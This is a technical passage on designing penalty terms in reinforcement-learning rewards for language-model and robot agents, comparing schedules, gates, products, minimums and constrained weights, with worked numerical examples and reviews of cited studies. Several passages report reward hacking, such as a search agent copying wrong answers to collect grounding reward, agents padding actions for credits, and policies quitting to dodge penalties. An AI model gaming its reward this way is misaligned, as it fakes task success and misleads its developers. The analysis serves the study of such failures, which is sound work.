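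With three seeds each, the full design takes 96 runs, the half design 48 and leaving one out 21. Few teams can do that many runs with a large model. Since the scores are stored term by term, teams can first re-score the sampled answers to work out the margin and load for all 32 combinations without any training. Only the combinations with a small or negative balance then need a run. Teams can also use a smaller model, although it will usually succeed less often and so fall into the trap sooner. Its results are therefore useful as a warning but a poor guide to how large the penalties can be.

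Results from one setup may not carry over to another. Knox reports that in experiments in the food-and-water world, the ranking of reward functions under one set of training conditions was almost unrelated to the ranking under another. In the accompanying study, 68% of users overfitted their rewards to the conditions they had tested. One user tried a reward that scored 138,092 on average with one algorithm, then chose another that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. Developers should therefore repeat at least the most important comparison with the final model, algorithm and training length.

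Testing the filters around a deployed model takes much less compute than testing training penalties, because switching off a filter requires no training. Seven filters have 128 combinations, but if the filters only block requests, developers can test every combination in one pass. They record each filter's decision on the same harmless requests without acting on it, then use the log to calculate which requests each combination would block. Safeguards that change how the model answers need real runs. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, for example, the refusals predicted for the combined safeguards differed from those of the assembled stack.

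## How to combine penalties and keep the target behaviour

On average, an attempt at the research assistant's task is worth pR − L, where p is the chance of success, R the reward for success and L the loss to penalties. If the stock reply scores higher, the developers can make the penalties smaller, as Krishnan and Evans did. They can also delay the penalties, give credits alongside them, stop adding the scores together, or let the training code adjust the penalty weights.

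### Learning the task first

Penalties do the most harm while p is low, so several robotics teams start with small weights and raise them. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024) tested a two-stage version that trains on the task reward alone, then adds the penalties at full weight.

The learner has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will lead to. The code switches stages once the critic's estimates for the actor's choices have stayed high enough for a set stretch of training. It stores every step with both rewards, so the second stage can reuse the experience from the first.

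They tried this on 15 simulated control tasks with a penalty on large actions, and ran each setup four times. With the penalty's weight at zero, staging made no difference. At higher weights, agents trained the ordinary way often failed to learn the task, for example when a simulated finger had to spin an object. Those agents got most of their score from keeping their actions small, while the staged agents learnt the task. Staging didn't help where the agent failed to learn the task in the first stage. It also made little difference for balancing a pole, where small actions are the right ones anyway.

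In three of the tasks, the team also wiped part of the learner's state at the switch. Wiping the networks removed much of the performance, but clearing the stored experience changed little. The benefit therefore comes mainly from starting the second stage with a policy that can already do the task, as the formula predicts.

A schedule can't help if the penalties outweigh the reward margin even for a skilled policy, because the second stage will then undo what the policy learned in the first. Freitag and colleagues report that some policies did get worse after the switch, though unstable training could also explain that. They set the threshold for the switch by hand. They also mention an earlier team that found a three-stage schedule largely ineffective.

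Yu, Turk and Liu (2018), in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, raised p and left L alone. They wanted simulated characters to walk without wasting energy. They noted that most designers, for fear of harming the main task, set the energy penalty so low that it hardly affects the motion. Yu and colleagues kept the penalty high and had the simulator push the character forward and hold it upright. This help weakened as the character improved, until it walked unaided. Without the help, the characters failed to move forward, keep their balance or both.

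The developers of the research assistant could do the same by placing the right documents near the top of its early search results and gradually withdrawing that help. This would suit a penalty they never want to relax, such as one on invented citations.

### Penalties that wait for success

A schedule treats all tasks alike, although a model may have mastered some questions and still fail others. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, researchers at Xiaomi describe a length penalty that the code switches on separately for each question. The model makes 16 attempts. If the share that succeed is no higher than a minimum A, nothing changes. If it is higher, the code takes a chosen percentile of the successful attempts' lengths as the reference length ℓ*. A successful attempt of length ℓ then earns

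R − X × [clip((ℓ/ℓ* − 1 − δ) / (s − δ), 0, 1)]^γ

where clip limits the fraction to between 0 and 1. X is the largest possible deduction, δ is the excess length that goes unpunished, s is the excess at which the deduction reaches X, and γ sets how steeply it grows (it isn't the discount factor here). Failed attempts lose nothing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that R = 1, X = 0.2, δ = 0.2, s = 1.2 and γ = 1, and that the reference length is 4,000 tokens. A successful answer of 4,800 tokens keeps its full reward. One of 6,400 tokens is 1.6 times the reference length, so it loses 0.2 × (1.6 − 1.2) = 0.08. Answers of 8,800 tokens or more lose 0.2, so even the longest correct answer scores 0.8, well above a failure. Questions the model rarely solves have no length penalty.

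The weakness is that the reference changes as the model changes. If all the successful answers to a question double in length, their penalties stay the same. The researchers state that the penalty improves generalisation and curbs the growth in length, but they give no figures where they introduce it. During the main training run, the models still used more tokens as their scores rose, so the penalty at most slowed the growth.

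There is a comparison for a related mechanism. On most coding tasks, a grading agent compares the attempts and ranks those that pass the tests. The code then moves some of the advantage from poor passes to good ones. Suppose eight of 16 attempts pass, so that each pass has an advantage of +0.5, and the grader gives four of them a quality factor of 0.5. Those four drop to +0.25, and the code rescales all eight so that their total stays at 4. The good passes end with +0.67 and the poor ones with +0.33. A poor pass still has a higher advantage than a failure, and the failures' advantages don't change.

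In coding-only runs of the smaller model, training without this grader made answers much longer, and more attempts hit the length limit. The pass rate stopped improving steadily. With the grader, the pass rate kept improving through step 52, and answers lengthened slowly.

The same report describes a penalty that doesn't change an attempt's total score. When a tool call is malformed, the code flags only the tokens in that call. In a successful attempt, the flagged tokens get no reinforcement, and the other tokens share what the flagged ones would have received. In a failed attempt, the flagged tokens are pushed down more and the others less. For example, suppose a failed attempt has 100 tokens, 10 of them flagged, and an advantage of −0.5. Doubling the push on the flagged tokens gives them −1 each, and the other 90 get about −0.44 each, so the total is still −50.

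The research assistant could use this method for failed searches, because a bad call would no longer make the whole attempt less worthwhile. The code balances the totals over the whole training batch, so failed attempts without a flag, including stock replies, are also discouraged slightly less. The method can't replace a length penalty, because no single token makes an answer too long.

### Pairing each penalty with a credit

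Li and Shi also penalise single actions and add a reward for the right action. Li works at Pine AI, whose assistant makes phone calls and handles customer service for its users. Such an agent must follow rules that don't affect whether it succeeds. If it phones someone outside business hours and resolves a dispute, a reward based only on the outcome still gives it the full score.

The RLVP method has two channels. One is the usual outcome reward. In the other, a program with fixed rules inspects every action. It applies a penalty to the tokens of an action that breaks a rule, such as calling before completing a required check, and adds a credit when the agent completes the check. The code normalises the two channels separately and then combines them.

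They give four design rules:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress, because the cheapest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take none.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the action that complies.
4. Make sure that the model sometimes takes the complying action, and that it can't fake it.

For the fourth rule, they add a few scripted demonstrations to the training and fade out both penalties and credits once the agent complies.

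On invented system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained on the outcome alone succeeded but broke a rule in nearly every episode. With RLVP, nearly every episode was free of violations and the success rate stayed high. The agents took about as many actions as before, so they weren't complying by doing less.

They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, where an agent types real commands into a computer and can do damage, for instance by deleting files. They ran each setup five times.

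| | RLVP | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 9.7% ± 6.0 | 12.2% ± 7.6 |
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

The fall in violations is large, and the ranges of the individual runs don't overlap. The agent clearly kept working, and its violations per productive action fell from about 0.9 to about 0.05.

The evidence that success didn't suffer is much weaker. Both agents failed about nine tasks in ten, so there was little success to lose. The difference of 2.5 points has a standard error of about 4.3, so the data are also compatible with a loss of 10 points, which would be most of the success there was. Li and Shi say this still needs testing on a capable model. According to the acknowledgements, a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper while they directed it by voice.

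In the experiment behind the second rule, researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems, using a proof checker that can verify each step, or tactic. They tried five training signals, with three runs each. A penalty on tactics that produced errors, with no outcome reward or credit for progress, brought success to essentially zero in all three runs. When they added credit for progress, one run reached 100%, but the other two still collapsed. No run collapsed under the three signals that had no penalty.

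This supports the rule about the outcome reward, but it fits poorly in a paper that recommends penalties. The penalty met the first rule because the checker identifies a bad tactic with certainty. But finding a proof normally involves trying tactics that fail, so the penalty punished work the task requires. A credit for progress didn't reliably offset this.

On a benchmark of airline customer service, general rules such as "confirm before calling" also led to inaction within a few training steps, because an agent that makes no risky calls can't break the rule. Rules taken from the airline's own procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, avoided this collapse when the developers faded them out early, but they still didn't beat training on the outcome alone. The remaining difficulty was working out which permitted change the customer wanted, which no rule could check.

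For the fourth rule, the researchers built a task in which the agent must read an access file and request permission before it can write to a protected file. If it skips either step, the write appears to succeed but does nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its instructions contained the rule. The reward for reading it was therefore never given, and every method that relied on rewards alone ended with zero success. With one demonstration, the model succeeded on every new example.

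Li and Shi also compared a fixed rule with a judge, which was a copy of the model that graded the model's actions. The judge caught every violation, but about 6% of its accusations were false. When each was used as a penalty, the fixed rule reduced violations and the judge barely did. Li and Shi call the rule decisive in every run, but over three runs its success rate was 33% with a spread of 47 points, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would give. This comparison used only penalties, so the failed runs may be further cases of the trap.

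A credit can encourage the wrong behaviour, as did the bonus that made Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle circle. If the research assistant earns 0.1 for each source it opens before citing, an answer with 12 needless citations earns more in credits than a correct answer earns for being correct. Giving each credit only once per attempt, or capping the total, prevents this. Credits also make productive behaviour harder to measure. In a bug-fixing experiment, an agent that earned credit for running tests ran many more of them, though Li and Shi concede that part of this increase is by construction. The agent still fixed essentially no bugs.

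### Gates, products and minimums

All the designs so far still add or subtract the separate scores at some point. The search agent with the near-identical queries shows what can go wrong with a plain sum. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the collection subtitled *What Broke & Why*, describes how its reward grew from one term to five:

R = F1 + w₁ × grounding − w₂ × cost − w₃ × redundancy − w₄ × invalid actions

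F1 measures the word overlap between the answer and the reference answer. Grounding measures how much of the answer appears in the retrieved text. The agent receives a separate reward for each, so it still gets the grounding reward for a wrong answer copied from a web page.

By step 1,000 the training score had risen to about 0.50, and the agent's answers were about 88% grounded. But the share of test questions it answered exactly had fallen from about 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. At step 1,302 the run collapsed into overlong output. After the team doubled the length limit, the run collapsed again at step 1,416. Verma blames the independent rewards, since changing their weights would only move the problem.

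That is plausible, but Verma writes that the agent learnt to search a lot, and by step 1,000 it was making about one search per question. One search and a copied phrase looks more like the vague answer that scored 0.5 in the earlier example, a low-effort way to avoid the penalties while collecting some reward. The size of the fall is also uncertain. Two later evaluations of the project's best agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8% and 23.1%, a larger difference than the drop from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma reports this disagreement but does not resolve it.

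The fix was a gate, a factor that lets the extra terms count only as far as the answer is correct:

R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (all the other terms)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The factor is 0 for a wrong answer, so wrong answers get no reward for being well grounded. It is 0.31 at F1 = 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect match.

A failed attempt also incurs no penalties, which matters more for the inaction trap. If penalties apply only to successes, an attempt is worth p(R − L) instead of pR − L. That is positive at any success rate above zero as long as L is smaller than R, so the 40% threshold in the earlier four-penalty example disappears. Liu and colleagues' length reward for correct answers and Xiaomi's length penalty have the same property.

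With this gate, the penalties on a perfect answer must still total less than about 1.37 for it to score above a wrong answer's 0. Penalties totalling 2 would give it 1 − 0.73 × 2 = −0.46.

Verma removed parts of the design to see what each contributed. Training on F1 alone collapsed at around step 600, when the agent began making a very large number of searches. Training on the ungated sum did not collapse, but performance declined. A gate with a fixed weight did worst of the four changes to the reward's structure or training. The published summary gives these results without figures. Three more runs, each meant to remove one term, were unfinished because one had run out of memory, one was on hold and one had not started.

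A gate can leave the model with nothing to learn from. Suppose the assistant makes eight attempts at a hard question and all are wrong, with F1 = 0. Some invented a citation, some searched carefully and missed one fact, and one sent the stock reply. All eight score 0, so the model learns nothing from them. At a success rate of 1%, all eight attempts fail in 92% of groups. An ungated sum would train the model to quit, but the model doesn't improve when the gate sets every score to 0 either.

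Verma recommends starting with worked examples, giving partial credit, or moving from easy tasks to hard ones before gating. A smooth gate also gives partial credit, which is its advantage over a switch between 0 and 1. Verma adds that a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable, but group comparison uses only the reward's value, not its derivative.

Gates are also wrong for faults that matter when the task fails. An invented citation does more harm in a wrong answer than in a right one, but the gate removes the penalty when the answer is wrong.

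A product goes further than a gate. For coding tasks that the model usually passes, Xiaomi's researchers multiply the test result, 0 or 1, by a score for the quality of the solution and another for how the agent worked:

R = test × solution quality × behaviour quality

A passing attempt never scores below a failing one. The tasks are chosen for their high pass rates, which avoids most groups in which every attempt fails. The quality scores still separate the attempts when all of them pass.

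Another option is to take the minimum, so that only the worst score counts. Li and Shi cite *Stop Summation* (Cheng et al., 2025) for the finding that adding up the scores of individual reasoning steps often makes training collapse. The paper proposes a "min-form" instead.

The four penalties of 0.3 from the first illustration make the rules easier to compare. For the product and the minimum, each fault lowers a quality score from 1 to 0.7. The gate used here applies the penalties only to correct answers.

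| Attempt | Sum | Gate | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no faults | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, one fault that three detectors flag | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| Correct, all four faults | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.24 | 0.7 |
| Wrong, all four faults | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stock reply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product and the minimum both keep a correct answer's reward above the stock reply's, however many faults the answer has. Overlapping detectors are still a problem under a product, because three flags at 0.7 for the same fault multiply to 0.34. Ten checks at 0.7 would leave a correct answer with 0.03.

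Taking the minimum avoids counting overlapping penalties more than once. But it also gives a model with four faults no credit for repairing three, and one faulty judge that always returns 0.2 would hide the other scores. A developer could take the minimum within each group of overlapping detectors and multiply the results. The three flags would then carry a combined penalty of 0.3, and penalties for separate faults would still compound.

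### Limits that set the weights

In a constrained design, the developers state how much of each fault they will accept, and the training code finds the weight. The task reward stays as it is, and each penalty's weight λ changes after every update:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (cost − limit))

The cost is how often the fault currently occurs, and η sets how fast the weight moves.

Suppose the developers accept unsupported claims in 10% of attempts, the current rate is 30%, and the weight λ and step size η are both 0.5. The new weight is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.6. If the rate later drops to 4% and stays there, each update lowers the weight by 0.03, and it reaches zero after 20 updates. A fixed penalty would keep lowering the reward for every false alarm long after the model had stopped making things up. The weight rises again if the rate goes back above 10%, so in practice it may swing up and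 down or settle at a value that keeps the rate near 10%.

The developers should count the fault per attempt, not per answer. Otherwise the model can meet the limit by sending more stock replies.

Limits can also conflict. Suppose that citing every claim takes space, so the share of overlong answers and the share with unsupported claims always add up to at least 50%. The developers set a limit of 20% on each. If both faults occur in 25% of attempts, both weights keep rising by 0.025 per update. The average penalty per attempt is a quarter of each weight, so with a task reward of 1 and a model that always succeeds, the expected reward for an attempt turns negative once both weights exceed 2. Starting from zero, they reach 2 after 80 updates. The stock reply then earns more than an attempt, and since it breaks neither limit, both weights fall back to zero within 20 updates. By then the model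 may have stopped making attempts, and so may not learn that research would earn more again.

Trying to write one good answer that meets all the limits would reveal the conflict before training. Capping the penalty weights would stop them from exceeding the reward margin, but the model would then miss a limit.

Another way to prevent this is to put the constraint on the task. In 2024, Mahankali, Lee and colleagues, in *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, trained a four-legged robot to use as little energy as possible among the policies that do the task as well as possible. They train two policies side by side. One pursues only the task, and the other pursues the task and low energy use. When the second falls behind the first on the task, the code raises the weight on the task. A robot that stands still uses little energy but falls far behind, so it can't satisfy the constraint.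 (The paper prints the update for this weight with the sign reversed; as written, it would lower the weight when the task suffered.)

They compared this with ordinary training at nine fixed energy weights, running each three times. On flat ground, their method did better on the task than any of the nine, but used slightly more energy than the best-tuned one. On rough ground, it matched the tuned policy at low speeds, did better from about 0.4 metres per second, and used less energy. Ordinary training without an energy penalty did badly on rough ground, so the penalty was helping the robot learn to walk.

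The method needs a second policy, which adds computation. It also still needed some tuning. The starting weight was 0.005 on flat ground and 0.0002 on rough ground, and the designers had to add a constant bonus for staying upright to keep the robot from learning to fall to escape the energy penalty. The tests were on robots, and a language model's task performance would be harder to track because it varies a great deal from question to question.

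Putting the task first also means that it overrides any penalty it conflicts with. That is sensible for penalties on energy use or answer length. If the penalty is for publishing someone's private data, developers want the penalty to override the task, and the stock reply is then sometimes the right answer.

### Choosing between the designs

Researchers disagree about the general remedy. Krishnan and Evans recommend small penalties that add up to less than half the typical reward. Li and Shi think penalties are fine if combined with a credit and an outcome reward. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues use only positive terms. In the constrained designs, the training code sets the weights.

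The four-penalty example shows where these remedies differ. The next table shows how much more an attempt scores than the stock reply, for models that succeed 25% and 90% of the time. Every attempt has all four faults.

| Design | 25% success | 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| Four penalties of 0.3 | −0.95 | −0.30 |
| A bonus of 0.3 for avoiding each fault | −0.95 | −0.30 |
| Penalties of 0.3, plus a credit of 0.3 for one checkable step | −0.65 | 0 |
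| Penalties of 0.15 | −0.35 | +0.30 |
| Penalties of 0.15, on successes only | +0.10 | +0.36 |
| Product of quality scores of 0.7 | +0.06 | +0.22 |

Bonuses for avoiding faults change nothing here, because the stock reply collects them all, as the robot that stood still did.

Halving the penalties is the simplest change, and most teams can test it immediately. It preserves the target behaviour in the skilled model but not in the unskilled one. It also discourages every fault less, including those that nobody wanted to tolerate, and a penalty too small to change the model's behaviour is useless.

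The credit helps both models equally, because the agent earns it whether or not it succeeds. It works best for faults with a clear opposite, such as citing a source without checking it. The only obvious opposite of a curt tone is a polite one, and the stock reply would earn credit for that too.

Applying penalties only to successes, or multiplying the scores, avoids penalizing a model for trying a task it can't yet do. This loses little for length and style, which matter less when the answer is wrong. Invented citations still have to be penalized in failed answers, so developers have to keep that penalty small, make the task easier at first, or pair the penalty with a credit.

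A constraint is not in the table because its weights change. It is most useful when developers can state a tolerable rate more easily than a penalty size, which is probably true of unsupported claims. They may not know whether to penalise each one by 0.1 or 0.3, but they can decide that one answer in ten containing such a claim is too many.
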